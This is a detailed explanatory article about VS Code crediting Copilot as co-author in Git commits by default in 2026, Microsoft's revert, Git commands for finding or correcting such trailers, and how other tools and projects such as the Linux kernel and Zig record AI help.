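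Other users looked for ways to avoid the Copilot credit. clutter55561 already had a hook, a script that Git runs on each new commit message, to keep out Claude's signature. It rejected any message longer than one line, so it would have blocked Copilot's trailer too. janice1999 had switched to Zed, a rival editor, and recommended that their team do the same.

Complaints were also piling up under the pull request, until its maintainers closed it to further comments. EasyTool reports that it was locked by May 4, and The Decoder that the reason given was spam. (EasyTool's page also advises readers to voice their opinion on the pull request, which by its own account they could no longer do.)

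### Vasyura's apology

Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologized on Hacker News over the weekend of May 2 and 3, in a post that sk reproduces in full. He denied any ill intent but conceded that the feature should not have run when `chat.disableAIFeatures` was on, and should not have credited AI with changes it had not made. He said he would work on both problems and meanwhile return the default to `off` in version 1.119. He also invited people to write to him at Microsoft with suggestions.

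Vasyura posted a similar list on GitHub. *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, a FreeBSD forums thread with the same title as indrora's, quotes it. In the GitHub post, he called the problem a "regression", meaning something that worked until a change broke it, and said the feature needed more test coverage before Microsoft changed the default. One FreeBSD user reasonably took this to mean that Microsoft would change the default again. Vasyura had apologised for releasing the feature too early and for its faults, but he did not say in either place that crediting Copilot by default was wrong in itself.

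According to Windows Central, Vasyura said he was reverting the change because of a bug, not because of the backlash. His reason matters because the default could return once someone fixes the bug. Hacker News users had pointed to a competing proposal, apparently from someone outside Microsoft, that gave widespread criticism as its reason.

Both reasons probably played a part. The bug was real, and it was a good reason not to leave the feature on by default. But Microsoft had responded to whatever it knew in late April by narrowing the default to `chatAndAgent`. It switched the feature off by default only after the large thread appeared, and did so within about a day.

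### Microsoft's statement of May 6

Microsoft published a longer explanation as issue #314311 in VS Code's GitHub repository on the day it released version 1.119, and blamed the false credits on the bug with other completions.

Microsoft also said it would not give credit for changes unrelated to AI and would ask for the user's consent before adding any trailer. It would review the trailer's wording and might include the name of the model. Consent was the most important of these promises, because the editor could have counted every completion correctly and still added a line that the user had never agreed to and could not see.

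Many readers were unimpressed. In extesy's thread about the statement, jwilliams could not tell whether Microsoft was apologising or what it was trying to achieve. Windows Central quotes a reply from martinbean, who called the bug explanation "utterly ridiculous".

### What the fix did and did not repair

Microsoft merged the fix, pull request #313931, on May 3 and released it with version 1.119. The fix changed the default of `git.addAICoAuthor` back to `off`, which left the feature on only for people with `all` or `chatAndAgent` in their settings.

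The pull request also made `chat.disableAIFeatures` override the co-author setting. Penligent's summary describes two checks, one in the component that tracks AI contributions and one in the Git extension. The override still matters with the default at `off` because a team might, for example, put `all` in a project's shared settings. A member who had disabled the AI features would now get no trailer.

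It is less clear whether Microsoft fixed the miscounting of other completions. It's FOSS says that #313931 also corrected "the detection issue" behind trailers on commits made without Copilot, but that may be a loose description of the new checks. Those checks stop the false credits for people who have disabled AI, but not for someone who uses a rival assistant with the AI features on and `git.addAICoAuthor` set to `all`.

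Microsoft's May 6 statement suggests that the work was unfinished. Three days after merging the fix, Microsoft still listed correct attribution among the things it intended to do. The 1.119 release notes don't mention a repair to the tracking, and Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026), published a week later, doesn't mention the feature at all. Microsoft may have repaired the tracking without announcing it, but users of `all` can't identify the first reliable version.

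A similar doubt applies to version 1.118, the release between the broad default and the revert. Its default was `chatAndAgent`, and if the editor followed the rule for that value, the bug with other completions should have stopped producing trailers for most people on April 29.

It is unclear from the reports whether 1.118 still credited Copilot wrongly. In adithyassekhar's thread, dhimmel reported the credit for a renamed variable around May 2 or 3. By then 1.118 had been out for several days, and its narrower default, `chatAndAgent`, should have prevented that credit. But dhimmel did not name a version, and Microsoft was rolling out 1.118 gradually, so they could easily still have had 1.117. Vasyura described both faults as still to be fixed that weekend, so 1.118 probably contained both, even if its default hid one of them. The Copilot trailer on a commit from the week of April 29 may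 therefore be inaccurate.

### What Microsoft had delivered by December

Microsoft has not announced the consent prompt, the new wording or the model's name in its release notes for VS Code 1.119, 1.120 or 1.145 (November 4).

Spencer Schoenberg contributed a setting to the November release that turns off Copilot's co-author trailer in the "agent host", according to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notes. The agent host is a separate process that keeps AI agents running after the user closes the editor, and by November new Copilot sessions in VS Code ran through it by default.

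A setting to turn the trailer off implies that agents in this process were adding one. Presumably `git.addAICoAuthor` did not control it, since a separate setting was needed. These trailers are much easier to justify than the ones from April, because an agent that makes its own commit has normally done some of the work. A user who sets `git.addAICoAuthor` to `off` and still finds Copilot credited in a commit in late 2026 may be seeing this other trailer rather than a return of the old bug.

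The default for `git.addAICoAuthor` is most likely still `off`. Microsoft set it to that value in 1.119, and none of the notes just mentioned lists a change. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence here than for most settings, because Microsoft didn't announce the switch to `all` in 1.117 or the switch back. The surest way to check is to look in the editor's settings, under Extensions and then Git.

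Microsoft's release notes could also mislead readers. In early December 2026, the page for version 1.118 still said that VS Code "now enables Git AI co-authoring by default", with no note that the next version had reversed this.

### Finding the line in existing history

A user in the same FreeBSD thread asked what would happen to the commits people had already made. Those commits stayed as they were, because Microsoft did not control most of the projects they were in, and an update to the editor could only change what it added to later commits.

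This command lists the commits in a project that name Copilot as co-author:

```
git log --all -i --grep="co-authored-by:.*copilot" --since=2026-04-22 --date=short --format="%h %cd %an %s"
```

Git prints one line for each matching commit, with a shortened ID, the date, the author and the title. `--all` covers every branch, and `-i` ignores capital letters. The `.*` lets the search find "GitHub Copilot" as well as "Copilot", because the name varies between tools. The start date is the release date of version 1.117, and anyone who used the Insiders build should search from April 16 instead.

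The search finds both accurate and false credits, and nothing in the commit distinguishes them. Only the author can say whether Copilot helped, and after a few months they may not remember. This also makes the damage hard to measure. UnknowingFool wrote on Slashdot that programmers had made 1.4 million commits before the revert, but gave no source and no way to tell how many falsely credited Copilot.

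### Removing it before anyone else has the commit

If the latest commit is still only on the programmer's own computer, removing the line is simple. They run this in a terminal:

```
git commit --amend
```

Git opens the commit message in a text editor, and the programmer deletes the Copilot line, saves and closes the file. It is best to have no other changes staged (marked for the next commit), because Git would add them to the amended commit. Using a terminal keeps VS Code's Git extension from adding the line again. For an older commit that is still private, `git rebase -i` lists recent commits, and the programmer can mark one with "reword" to edit its message.

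ninjahawk1, whose instructions on frontpage begin the same way, adds a second step for a commit that is already on a server such as GitHub:

```
git push --force-with-lease
```

An ordinary push would fail because the server has the old commit and the programmer now has a different one. This command replaces the server's version, but fails if someone else has added work there that the programmer has not fetched. It is usually harmless on a branch that only one person uses, but it creates work for everyone else on a shared branch.

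### Why later commits change too

Suppose Priya Nair's commit with the Copilot line has the ID `4d80c3`, and her team has since added two more. If Priya removes the line, her commit gets a new ID, and because each commit contains its parent's ID, Git has to replace the two later ones as well:

```
before:  9f27ab -> 4d80c3 -> b1e652 -> 77fa09
after:   9f27ab -> e35a1d -> 08c9f4 -> c62b7e
```

The project's files are the same in both rows. Only the commit before Priya's keeps its ID.

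Commenters on UnknowingFool's post argued about whether the co-author lines were permanent, as the post claimed. ceoyoyo replied that Git has tools for rebuilding a history from the first changed commit onward, and that people regularly use them after committing a password or key by accident. ceoyoyo guessed that rebuilding might take a few hours for a project with many commits. UnknowingFool answered that the old commits would still exist somewhere.

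Both were partly right. Anyone with permission to overwrite the shared branch can remove the line from the project's history. But they cannot delete the old commits from other people's computers, and a colleague who merges an old branch can bring the line back. Links to the old commit IDs in bug reports and release records will no longer match the project's current history, and any rewritten commits that were cryptographically signed have to be signed again. GitHub's list of contributors may also be out of date. One Slashdot commenter said it still showed AI tools weeks after developers had rewritten the commits that named them.

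### When to leave it or add a correction

Rewriting commits to remove a trivial credit is rarely worthwhile in a busy public project. If Copilot supplied only a comma, rewriting a hundred later commits would cause far more confusion than leaving the credit in place. A false credit that might matter to an employer or a customer is more serious, but a written correction may be enough.

Git allows this without changing the commit:

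```
git notes add -m "Copilot did not contribute to this commit." 4d80c3
```

The note then appears beneath the commit in `git log`. Git does not share notes by default, so Priya would have to push this one and her colleagues would have to fetch it. An entry in the project's issue tracker, with the commit's ID and a short explanation, is easier for outsiders to find.

One project under 3GPP, which develops mobile phone standards, opened such an issue to have the line removed and the commit message corrected. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* identifies the commit as `bbbd2962`, quotes the Copilot trailer and attributes it to a bug in "one of the intermediate VS Code releases". Anyone who later questions the commit can read the issue to learn why Copilot's name was there.

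## What a false Copilot credit can cost

Because of the false credit in the 3GPP project, someone had to open an issue to ask for a corrected commit message. Other developers spent time finding the cause or cleaning up their histories. Lost time is the only well-documented harm, though the bigger fears were about jobs, refused contributions, copyright and insurance. Windows Central, The Decoder and heise online reported on the complaints, but none names a person who lost a job, a project that turned down a contribution or a company that went to court because of the trailer.

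Such cases may exist unreported, because employers seldom publicise dismissals and a maintainer who sees Copilot's name can close a pull request without giving a reason. But for now the serious harms are hypothetical, and some are much more plausible than others.

### Looking like a rule-breaker at work

The best-known complaint came from a user called PufPufPuf2, whom Windows Central quoted in its headline. PufPufPuf2 never wanted co-author trailers and objected that the new default had added them invisibly. They wrote, "Now I could look like I use a not-company-approved AI," and said this "could cost people their jobs".

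Some employers forbid Copilot because it sends code to an outside company's servers. In a discussion of Windows Central's article on the forum PieFed, one user thought that any company that fired people over the trailer would be even dumber than the change. Another replied that at a company that bans Copilot, its name on someone's work is a serious warning sign. Because VS Code had also added false credits, the employer would have to either review every suspicious commit or dismiss them all and let real offenders off.

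An employee in this position has a good defence. Microsoft has admitted the fault, and the commit date and VS Code version may show that it affected the commit. The employer may also have better evidence than the trailer, such as network logs or records of who has a Copilot account. A contractor is at greater risk, because a client who finds the trailer a year later may never have heard of the bug and may not ask the contractor about it.

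Even without the bug, the trailer is a poor test of whether someone broke this kind of ban. Copilot is sent the surrounding code in order to make a suggestion, so a programmer who dismissed every suggestion would still have sent the company's code outside, but would have received no trailer. If the bug counted words accepted from the editor's ordinary completion list, a programmer could also have received a trailer without sending any code.

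### Contributions refused as AI work

Some open-source projects ban AI-generated code or require contributors to disclose it. A false credit could get handwritten code refused, or make a contributor who truthfully declared no AI use look like a liar.

Maintainers can reject code because they suspect that AI wrote it. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the commits carried no AI tool's signature.

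That dispute suggests how one over VS Code's false credits might go, though it had nothing to do with them. Under the `all` setting, autocompletion alone would have put Copilot's name on the commits, and readers would probably have taken the credit as a confession.

### Does the trailer endanger copyright?

Several commenters under UnknowingFool's Slashdot post feared that programmers would lose the copyright in their own code because of the trailer. They reasoned that US law gives no copyright to AI-generated work, and that these commits now listed an AI as an author.

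They were roughly right about the law. US copyright protects only works with a human author. In a January 2025 report on generative AI, the US Copyright Office concluded that nobody can claim copyright in material that an AI determined by itself. It also concluded that writing prompts, at least with the tools then available, does not give people enough control over the result to make them its authors. But people who use AI as an aid keep the copyright in what they write themselves, in their creative changes to the AI's output, and in their creative selection and arrangement of the material. How much human work is enough depends on the case.

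The leading court decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named an AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The appeals court said that people can still hold copyright in works they make with AI's help, but it did not decide how much help would rule out copyright, which most programmers would want to know.

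For code, the rule means asking who wrote which parts. If Priya Nair writes two hundred lines and accepts a comma from Copilot, the comma makes no difference to her copyright. If Copilot's agent generates a whole module from a one-sentence request and she commits it unread, a court might well find that nobody owns the module. (Some code has no protection whoever wrote it, because it is too short or because there is only one sensible way to write it.)

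The trailer changes none of these answers. It is weak evidence of who wrote the code, because it covers the whole commit and the editor sometimes added it by mistake. On Slashdot, batkiwi compared it to a name that a tutorial's author hides in a file students copy. The name might end up in all the students' commits, but the tutorial's author would not own their code.

A false trailer could still be a nuisance in a lawsuit. If a company sues a competitor for copying its program, the competitor could point to Copilot's name throughout the program's history and argue that an AI wrote the copied parts. The company could answer with earlier drafts, testimony from its programmers and Microsoft's admission. This should usually be enough, but lawyers and expert witnesses cost money, and after several years the programmers may have left.

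The trailer might also complicate copyright registration, which the owner of a US work must normally complete before suing. The Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount. A company that used trailers to find this material could give up its claim to code that its own staff had written. If it ignored the trailers, an opponent might later accuse it of hiding AI use. But the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that an honest mistake of fact or law in an application does not invalidate the registration.

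The credit also does not make Copilot or Microsoft a part owner of the code. Copilot cannot be an author, for the same reason that Thaler's system could not. Microsoft could acquire a programmer's copyright only through a written transfer signed by the owner, and a line that the editor adds without the programmer seeing it is not a signed transfer.

### The insurance argument

The Register raised insurance as another risk. Some insurers no longer want to cover losses caused by AI, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. If a customer sued a software company over faulty code, an insurer with such an exclusion could point to Copilot's name in the commit and refuse to pay. A company that had told its insurer it used no AI-generated code might also face questions about whether that was true.

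An insurer could refuse a claim on this basis only if the policy contained an exclusion that covered it. Software companies usually insure against faulty code through professional liability policies, which have their own wording. In the US, the insurer must generally prove that an exclusion applies, and a trailer would be weak evidence because it does not show that Copilot wrote the faulty lines, or any lines at all. The possibility is a good reason for a company to keep a written correction of an important false credit, but there is no sign yet that an insurer has used a false credit to refuse a claim.

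### How far false credits weaken the true ones

False credits also make the accurate ones less useful. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 commits, Copilot contributed to 300, and VS Code credits it for all 300. If VS Code also credits Copilot for 10% of the other 700, it adds 70 false credits, so 300 of the 370 credits are accurate. The table also shows what happens if VS Code makes more mistakes or Copilot contributes to fewer commits.

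| Commits with Copilot's help | Other commits falsely labelled | Total labels | Labels that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70 (10% of 700) | 370 | 81% |
| 300 | 210 (30% of 700) | 510 | 59% |
| 50 | 95 (10% of 950) | 145 | 34% |

The error rate is the same in the first and last rows, but two thirds of the labels in the last row are false because that row has so few true ones. The trailer is therefore least reliable where it could do the most harm. If a company bans Copilot and all its staff obey, every label is false.

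The example assumes that the editor labels every commit Copilot helped with, but commits made from a terminal get no trailer. These missing labels can offset the false ones in the total. If 70 of the 300 Copilot commits in the first row came from a terminal, the company would count exactly 300 labels and conclude that they were correct, although 70 were on the wrong commits.

Some people worried that false credits would also protect those who had used AI. A user in the PieFed discussion pointed out that the credits "give cover to people who are vibe-coding", meaning those who let an AI write their code with little or no review. They could now say that VS Code put the message on everything. An honest employee would give the same defence, and nothing in the commit would show an employer who was telling the truth.

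### Studies that count trailers

Researchers have a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues explain that it used to be essentially impossible to tell from a project's history whether anyone had used AI completions. Coding agents were easier to study because many sign their commits. VS Code's `all` setting made completions harder to distinguish from agents, because a word completed by AI could now leave the same kind of trace as an agent.

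*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) relies on that distinction. The study labels a commit as an agent's if "claude", "cursor" or "copilot" appears in its author or co-author line, and found 48,563 such commits in 1,219 projects. It came out in February, before the false credits began. Anyone who applied the same rule to commits from late April would count Priya's comma as an agent's work and misread even some of the accurate credits.

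False credits can distort findings about the quality of AI-written code as well as its quantity. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used co-author trailers and three other signals to collect about 302,600 AI-credited commits, including 118,012 for Copilot. They ran automated checks on the code before and after each commit and found that 7.5% of the commits credited to Copilot introduced at least one problem, the lowest rate of the five assistants they compared.

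Suppose the rate for commits without AI were 15%, a figure invented for this example. If only 81% of the Copilot labels were true, as in the first row of the table, Copilot's apparent rate would rise from 7.5% to about 8.9%. If 59% were true, the apparent rate would be about 10.6%. In both cases, Copilot would look worse because of code that people had written. If people made fewer mistakes than Copilot, the false labels would make Copilot look better.

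Liu and colleagues checked their labels on 100 commits. Two of them inspected the commits and confirmed the credited assistant in all 99 that were still available. But they checked against the commits' own metadata and messages, where a false credit looks the same as a true one. Their data ends in March 2026, so the new default could not have affected it, but the same check would not catch false credits in a later study.

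A few false labels can change how a study classifies a project if the study uses a cut-off. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) calls AI use in a project "pervasive" when it detects AI assistance in more than 20% of the commits. If a project had 100 commits, 15 of them correctly labelled as AI-assisted, six false credits would be enough to move it into that group.

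Researchers who ignored trailers and counted only commits from an AI tool's own account would miss many of the tool's commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in data up to autumn 2025. Searching by account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or about 3%.

For Copilot, the account is more useful, because its cloud agent is the author of its own commits. Horikawa and colleagues identify Copilot by account, so a false trailer could not add a commit to their Copilot group, even though their data runs to August 2026. They also exclude commits with a recognised AI signature from their human group. A falsely credited commit would therefore probably drop out of the comparison, which does much less damage than counting it as Copilot's work.

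The same study advises researchers to treat counts based on signatures as a lower bound, because developers can switch signatures off. But a count of Copilot trailers isn't a reliable lower bound if the data includes false credits. It could be too high or too low.

Researchers also can't easily filter out the false credits by looking at the code. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from millions of commits and tested whether software could still identify the ones from agents. On their full test set, only about a third of the commits that the best detector flagged came from agents. The detector relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change, neither of which would reveal an accepted completion.

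At least one study that covers the weeks in question counts these credits as evidence of AI involvement. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for AI involvement in the fixes behind GitHub's published security warnings, which they collected in September 2026. They found 448 warnings linked to commits that directly credited an AI tool, most often Claude, followed by Copilot. Those commits could include a security fix from late April that falsely credited Copilot.

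The study calls these fixes "candidate" cases and notes that users supply Git's metadata themselves. It also removed 29 warnings in which the software had mistaken a person's name for an AI tool's. That check would not catch VS Code's mistakes, because the trailer does refer to Copilot and only the claim of authorship is false.

Researchers who use Copilot trailers from this period could run their analysis with and without the commits made after April 22 that carry the address `copilot@github.com`. If the result changes much, they should not rely on it. The end date is harder to choose than the start, because some people kept using version 1.117 after Microsoft released the fix.

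### The missing count

Nobody has published a reliable count of the false credits. UnknowingFool's unsourced figure of 1.4 million commits does not appear in the heise online article that the Slashdot post links to.

AI Beat reported in May that more than 4 million commits on GitHub carried a Copilot co-author line, counting both true and false credits. remio's *Microsoft Secretly Made Copilot a Co-Author on 4 Million Commits* presented this total as the number of commits affected by Microsoft's change. But the total would also include commits in which Copilot wrote most of the code, and commits by people who had turned the setting on in March.

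Robbes and colleagues found about 190,000 matches for Copilot as author or co-author when they searched GitHub on October 20, 2025. Subtracting that number from the total for the following May would probably overstate the number of false credits, because people were using coding agents much more by then and a large part of the increase was probably genuine. The two searches may also have used different terms.

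Totals like these also depend heavily on the search method. In the same October search, Robbes and colleagues got about 35,500 matches for the name of Copilot's cloud agent. Khosravani and Mockus used a separate archive of public code and found 1,127,201 commits by that agent up to about the same time, more than thirty times as many. A difference between two searches could therefore easily come from their methods rather than from what VS Code did.

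A public search also leaves out private projects, including most of the company code in which a false credit could get someone into trouble at work. Microsoft may know how often the editor added the line, if it collected that information, but that count would not separate the false credits from the true ones. The best way to estimate the share of false credits would be to pick a random sample of Copilot-credited commits from the last week of April and ask the people who made them whether Copilot had helped write the code.

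## How other tools and projects record AI help

When Dmitriy Vasyura apologized for the Copilot credits, he said many similar tools did the same. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a trailer crediting itself to its commits by default. OpenAI's Codex has had a trailer too, though it probably wasn't on for everybody. But both are agents that run Git themselves, so their trailers work differently from the one in VS Code.

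### Claude Code and Codex

If a user asks Claude Code in plain English to commit some changes, it runs ordinary Git commands on the user's computer. According to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, it ends the message with a trailer that names the model, for example:

```
Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

To stop this, the user adds `"attribution": false` to the file `~/.claude/settings.json`. Some guides still recommend an older key, `includeCoAuthoredBy`, which Anthropic has deprecated.

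According to Anthropic's documentation, a project's shared Claude Code settings override a user's personal ones, and an organisation's managed settings override both. A company that wanted a record of AI use could presumably keep the credit on for all its staff. The same settings files also control Claude Code's extension for VS Code, so even if someone has set `git.addAICoAuthor` to `off`, Claude may still be credited in commits it makes inside the editor.

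Users can usually see Claude's trailer before the commit is made. Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command unless the user has already allowed it, and a commit command normally includes the commit message. Users who have chosen "Yes, and don't ask again" for commits don't get this prompt.

Codex credited `Codex <noreply@openai.com>` as co-author when a feature called `codex_git_commit` was on. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* described a setting called `commit_attribution`, which changed the text of the co-author trailer or, if left as an empty string, disabled "automatic attribution". That description suggests that attribution was on by default, but OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, as of May, specified that the setting had an effect only if the user had also enabled `codex_git_commit`.

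Judging by the Chinese edition (*示例配置*), OpenAI had removed `commit_attribution` from its old place in the sample file by September. OpenAI may have dropped the trailer or moved the setting. A test commit would show whether the trailer still appears.

| | VS Code 1.117 | Claude Code | Codex (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the commit | The user | The agent | The agent |
| Who adds the trailer | The Git extension, after the user clicks | The agent, in its own message | The agent, in its own message |
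| On by default | Yes (off again since 1.119) | Yes | No, it needs a feature switch |
| How to turn it off | `git.addAICoAuthor` set to `off` | `"attribution": false` | `commit_attribution = ""` |
| Visible before the commit | No | Yes, if the agent asks before running the command | Yes, if the agent asks before running the command |

These differences affect anyone counting AI-assisted commits. A researcher found Claude's trailer in many commits but no marker in those from Codex, and asked on OpenAI's forum, *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?* Comparing the two tools by trailers would have made Codex look almost unused.

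### Signing one's own commit

When an agent makes a commit, its involvement is already clear. VS Code had to infer Copilot's involvement from a record that mixed human and AI edits, and it misclassified some of them.

The agent's knowledge has limits too. Suppose Priya Nair types her whole invoice exporter by hand and then asks Claude Code to commit it. Claude would presumably sign the commit, although it wrote only the message. If Claude writes the exporter and Priya commits it herself, the trailer will be missing. So Claude's trailer is excellent evidence that Claude made the commit and somewhat weaker evidence that it wrote the code. (People who let an agent make their commits have usually had it write something as well.)

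Some programmers prefer to name the agent as the author. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) gives settings that put "Claude Code" in both the author and committer fields and turn off the co-author line. Commits made by hand keep the programmer's name, so the two are easy to tell apart in `git log`. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (2026) does the same for Codex and recommends it to teams whose agents make many small commits.

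This works well as long as each commit contains only one party's work. It also removes the person who gave the instructions from the record, which some projects would not accept.

### The Linux kernel's sign-off and its abandoned label

The Linux kernel requires the person who submits a patch to take full responsibility for it, including any AI-generated code. They must review that code, check that its licence is compatible, and add a "Signed-off-by" trailer, which certifies a statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. AI agents must not add this trailer.

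For most of 2026 the kernel also asked contributors to say when AI had helped. The rule came out of a meeting of senior kernel developers in late 2025, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts, and shipped with Linux 7.0. A patch to the general guide for contributors, *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, warned that leaving out the label "may impede the acceptance of your work". The label had this format, with the kernel's own example below it:

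```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are specialised programs for analysing code. Under the rule, contributors were not supposed to list basic tools such as compilers and editors, which would have addressed dhimmel's objection about automatic formatters.

In July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name in the label with "LLM", for large language model. He complained in his patch that naming models gave proprietary software companies "free advertising" while giving reviewers almost no information. VS Code's users had made much the same complaint about Copilot's name. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated the patch for comment in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026). He also mentioned that at least one maintainer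 was removing the labels from patches before accepting them.

By September the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asked only for this:

```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to abolish the requirement. He argued that many people ignored it, that it advertised AI companies and that nobody had explained what the information was for (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, answered the first point with "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted in Stoakes, 2026).

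The Linux kernel had a rule that contributors label changes made with AI help, but some didn't follow it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the label on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3, about 10%. The graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using LLMs. Someone who uses an LLM may not use it for every patch, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash.

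On October 8, 2026, the maintainers agreed at their annual summit in Prague to drop the label. They still want to know how a patch was made, but suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the introductory e-mail sent with a series of patches. Kroah-Hartman had come to agree by then, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The article cautioned in mid-October that the change had not yet been merged.

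The Linux kernel has evidently since dropped its requirement for the "Assisted-by" label. In November, its *AI Coding Assistants* document had no section on attribution, and its instructions for AI assistants that fix bugs no longer told them to add the label. The rule on human sign-off was unchanged. Reports from the spring that describe the label as a kernel requirement are out of date.

### Zig's ban

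The Zig programming language project has no need to label AI help because it accepts none. Its *Code of Conduct*, as published in July 2026, forbids LLM-generated code and prose. It also forbids using an LLM to fix spelling, translate a comment, find bugs or brainstorm ideas that the contributor then writes up in their own words.

The main reason is that maintainers have limited time. In a passage quoted in *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, the Zig team argues that a popular project eventually receives more pull requests than it can handle. Zig's maintainers treat reviewing a newcomer's work as an investment in someone who may become a trusted contributor. That investment is wasted if an LLM did most of the work, and a maintainer who wanted an LLM's solution could ask for one directly.

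VS Code's broadest setting, `all`, suits projects with a rule like Zig's better than it suits most others. Zig's rule sets no minimum, so even one word from Copilot breaks it, and a contributor might welcome a warning. But the warning would have to appear before the commit, and it would miss AI-assisted translation and brainstorming.

Bans this strict can be hard to keep. Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, gave up its total ban in November 2026, as Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports. It now tries to reduce AI-generated contributions and allows exceptions when necessary. A project that allows exceptions has to know which contributions need them, so it depends more on honest labels than a project that refuses all AI-generated work.

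### What the words claim

The "Co-authored-by" line credits Copilot in the same way as Ana Silva, the colleague in the invented commit. Readers would expect Ana to have written part of the change and to be able to explain it. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* calls the line a "human-identity trailer" and concludes that it is the wrong place to record AI use. In adithyassekhar's thread on Hacker News, sergeivaskov joked that if Copilot was a co-author for suggesting a comma, it should also answer for its bugs when the system failed at two in the morning.

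"Assisted-by" claims less. It tells readers that someone used a tool and leaves the person as the only author. That would be a fair description of an accepted comma, and Microsoft could adopt something like it in the review of the wording that it has promised. (The choice of word makes little legal difference.)

A better-worded trailer would still not have shown how much of the code AI wrote. Suppose one commit contains a 600-line file that an agent generated, and another contains 600 lines that Priya typed, plus one word she accepted from Copilot. Both commits would carry the same trailer, whichever wording was used. A reviewer who gave both extra scrutiny would waste time on Priya's code, and one who had learned to ignore the label would miss the generated file.

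The kernel's developers noticed this too. Jori Koolstra argued, in a message quoted in another reply by Stoakes (2026), that reviewers need to know what an LLM was used for, and that the mere fact of its use matters much less. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's patch, showed a version that he had taught an agent to write:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

"Codegen" means that the LLM generated code. This label is more useful than a bare name, and it still fits on one line. But it doesn't show which code the LLM generated or how much, and it depends on the agent's own account.

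### Recording help line by line

A more precise record has to start while the code is being written. Git AI, an add-on for Git, does this with hooks in the coding agent. In Codex, according to Git AI's *Codex*, the hooks run whenever the agent writes or edits a file, and Git AI attaches the resulting attributions when the user commits. It can also save the prompts. Because it tracks each of the agent's edits as it happens, Git AI can separate Priya's lines from the agent's within a single file, which a trailer can't do.

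Git AI records AI help only on computers where someone has installed it. The first step in its instructions for missing attributions is to check that the computer runs Git AI's version of the `git` command instead of the ordinary one. A contributor without it leaves no record, and an open-source project can hardly make every volunteer install it. Code that someone copies from a chatbot in a web browser never passes through an agent's hooks, so it would look like the person's own work.

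Even better tracking can't settle who deserves credit for code. If Copilot writes a line and Priya changes half of it, the record needs a rule for whose line it is. If she designs the whole program and an agent types it, a line-by-line record will credit the agent with nearly everything. Such a record is good for finding generated code after a security problem, but it is a poor measure of who did the thinking.

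### Should disclosure be the default?

The best argument for disclosure by default is that reviewers need the information and won't get it otherwise. One kernel developer in the July mailing-list thread wanted to know how to review the patch at hand and had no interest in statistics. People can usually explain code they wrote, but they may not understand generated code they submit, however tidy it looks. At the Prague summit, Arnd Bergmann welcomed a joke proposal for a "Not-assisted-by" label because it would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

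Manual labels have worked poorly in the kernel even though its rules require them, and optional labels would presumably do worse. Claude Code adds its trailer automatically, which has let researchers find hundreds of thousands of its commits.

Opponents can answer that people who dislike a label will remove it. In adithyassekhar's thread, jb_briant said they had told Claude to stop "watermarking" commits and had rewritten a project's whole history to remove the credits, which made them feel exposed. Linux creator Linus Torvalds argued in January that rules about labels would not stop low-quality AI submissions, because the people who send them don't label them.

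That is a good objection to a label people must type, but a weaker one to an automatic label, since somebody who submits code without reading it may well not bother to change a setting either. An automatic label would still catch many careless people, though it would miss determined cheats.

The argument for opt-in is that the person named as the author is responsible for the commit, including its message, so a program should not add a claim that the person hasn't seen. Torvalds similarly insisted in October that what matters for the kernel is whether contributors understand their code, not which tools they used. He sarcastically suggested that anyone who disagreed should give up compilers and write in assembly language.

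The comparison with compilers isn't very convincing, because kernel reviewers have to review an LLM's output, while with a compiler they read only the source code that a person wrote. But Torvalds's broader point still holds, since a contributor who understands the patch can answer questions about it however it was written.

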